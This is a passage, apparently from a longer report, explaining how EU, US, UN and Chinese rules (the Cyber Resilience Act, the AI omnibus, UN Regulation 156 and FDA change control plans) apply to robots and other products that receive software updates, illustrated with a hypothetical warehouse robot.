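Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most products that connect to a device or network, including many household robots that the Machinery Regulation excludes. It also treats a manufacturer's cloud service as part of the product if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, so a missing ownership check in the cloud would be a defect in the product.

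The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notice. A flaw that a researcher has demonstrated but no attacker has used doesn't trigger these deadlines.

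Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027:

- The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and its default settings must be secure.
- The manufacturer must keep a list of software components and have a policy for receiving reports of flaws.
- It must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people would normally use the product for less time.
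- Security updates must normally be free and, where technically feasible, separate from new features.
- Each security update must stay available for at least ten years or the rest of the support period, whichever is longer.

The support period must be at least five years and must reflect how long customers can expect to use the product. A manufacturer that sells a warehouse robot with an expected life of ten years will find it hard to justify ending support after five. The law also requires manufacturers, where feasible, to release security fixes separately from new models.

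### The AI omnibus

Until 2026, AI systems with a safety role in machinery were also due to come under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act, which cover matters such as training data, human oversight, accuracy and record-keeping. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and removed machinery from the products to which those rules apply directly.

The Commission now has to add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through a *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers given by an existing law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until the machinery rules have their own AI standards, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act.

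The main argument for the change is that two laws could make a manufacturer do the same work twice. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a company should now need one assessment where it might have needed two. In ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen says the simpler rules would help innovation "without lowering the bar on safety". A director at the security company Check Point welcomes the reduction in overlapping paperwork in the same article, though he is discussing the whole package and his company doesn't build machines.

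The omnibus's own introduction weakens the argument about duplication. It says the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them" and already lets companies combine the assessments. The two laws could still overlap in practice, but companies had a way to reduce the extra work.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change leaves workers with too little protection until 2028. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. In this example, nobody has a record that could show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system caused the failure. The article also argues that standards can't replace duties missing from the law.

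The example is strongest on training data, because the Machinery Regulation has no specific rules for it. It is weaker on records, because the regulation requires a year of data about the braking system's safety decisions and an assessment by an outside body if the system counts as "self-evolving", which is an undefined term. The worry about missing records is more convincing if the system doesn't count as self-evolving.

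The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, so moving machinery out of the act doesn't lengthen the gap if the Commission finishes on time. But the AI Act's rules would have started automatically. The machinery rules depend on the Commission writing a new measure and on the European Parliament and Council not objecting to it, so a late or weak measure would leave a gap.

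The change may make little difference for robot 217. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products apply only when an outside body has to assess the product. The robot has no machine learning in its safety functions, so it probably wouldn't have met that condition.

### Rules for products that keep changing

The Machinery Regulation mainly concerns whether a product is safe when it goes on sale and whether a later change is substantial. Two other sets of rules deal more directly with regular updates.

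UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. An approval authority first checks the manufacturer's system for managing updates. Before each release, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive the update, check that the update is compatible with them and assess whether it affects any approved function. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

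Such a system would help a robot manufacturer know which version each robot runs. It wouldn't necessarily catch an unexpected side effect, such as Waymo's school bus fault. The United States doesn't apply UN Regulation 156, so Waymo didn't have to follow it there.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan*. For devices with AI, the FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, set out the methods for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a new application.

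This resembles the change statement for version 8, except that a regulator agrees to the limits beforehand. Suppose robot 217's plan allowed retraining for new packaging if the arm stayed at least 37 centimetres from the test dummy and the robot refused all 20 overweight boxes. Version 8's arm came within 31 centimetres of the dummy, and the robot refused only 17 boxes, so the manufacturer couldn't release version 8 under the plan.

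An approved plan makes it harder for a manufacturer to change the limits after seeing disappointing results, but it takes time to prepare and can't cover changes nobody has thought of. The Machinery Regulation gives manufacturers a reason to write similar plans, because a planned update isn't a substantial modification. But if a manufacturer is allowed to assess its own robot, no authority has to approve the plan in advance.

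### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but that duty falls on the warehouse operator rather than the robot's manufacturer. The national robot safety standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. Makers of consumer robots have to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, generally within 24 hours of learning of them. California requires connected devices to have reasonable security features, such as a different built-in password for each device.

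China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that sell network products to fix security flaws, tell users about them and provide security maintenance for the agreed period. Separate rules, in force since September 2021, require these companies to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The deadline applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw, so a manufacturer that sells the same robot in China and the EU may have to report the flaw in China first.
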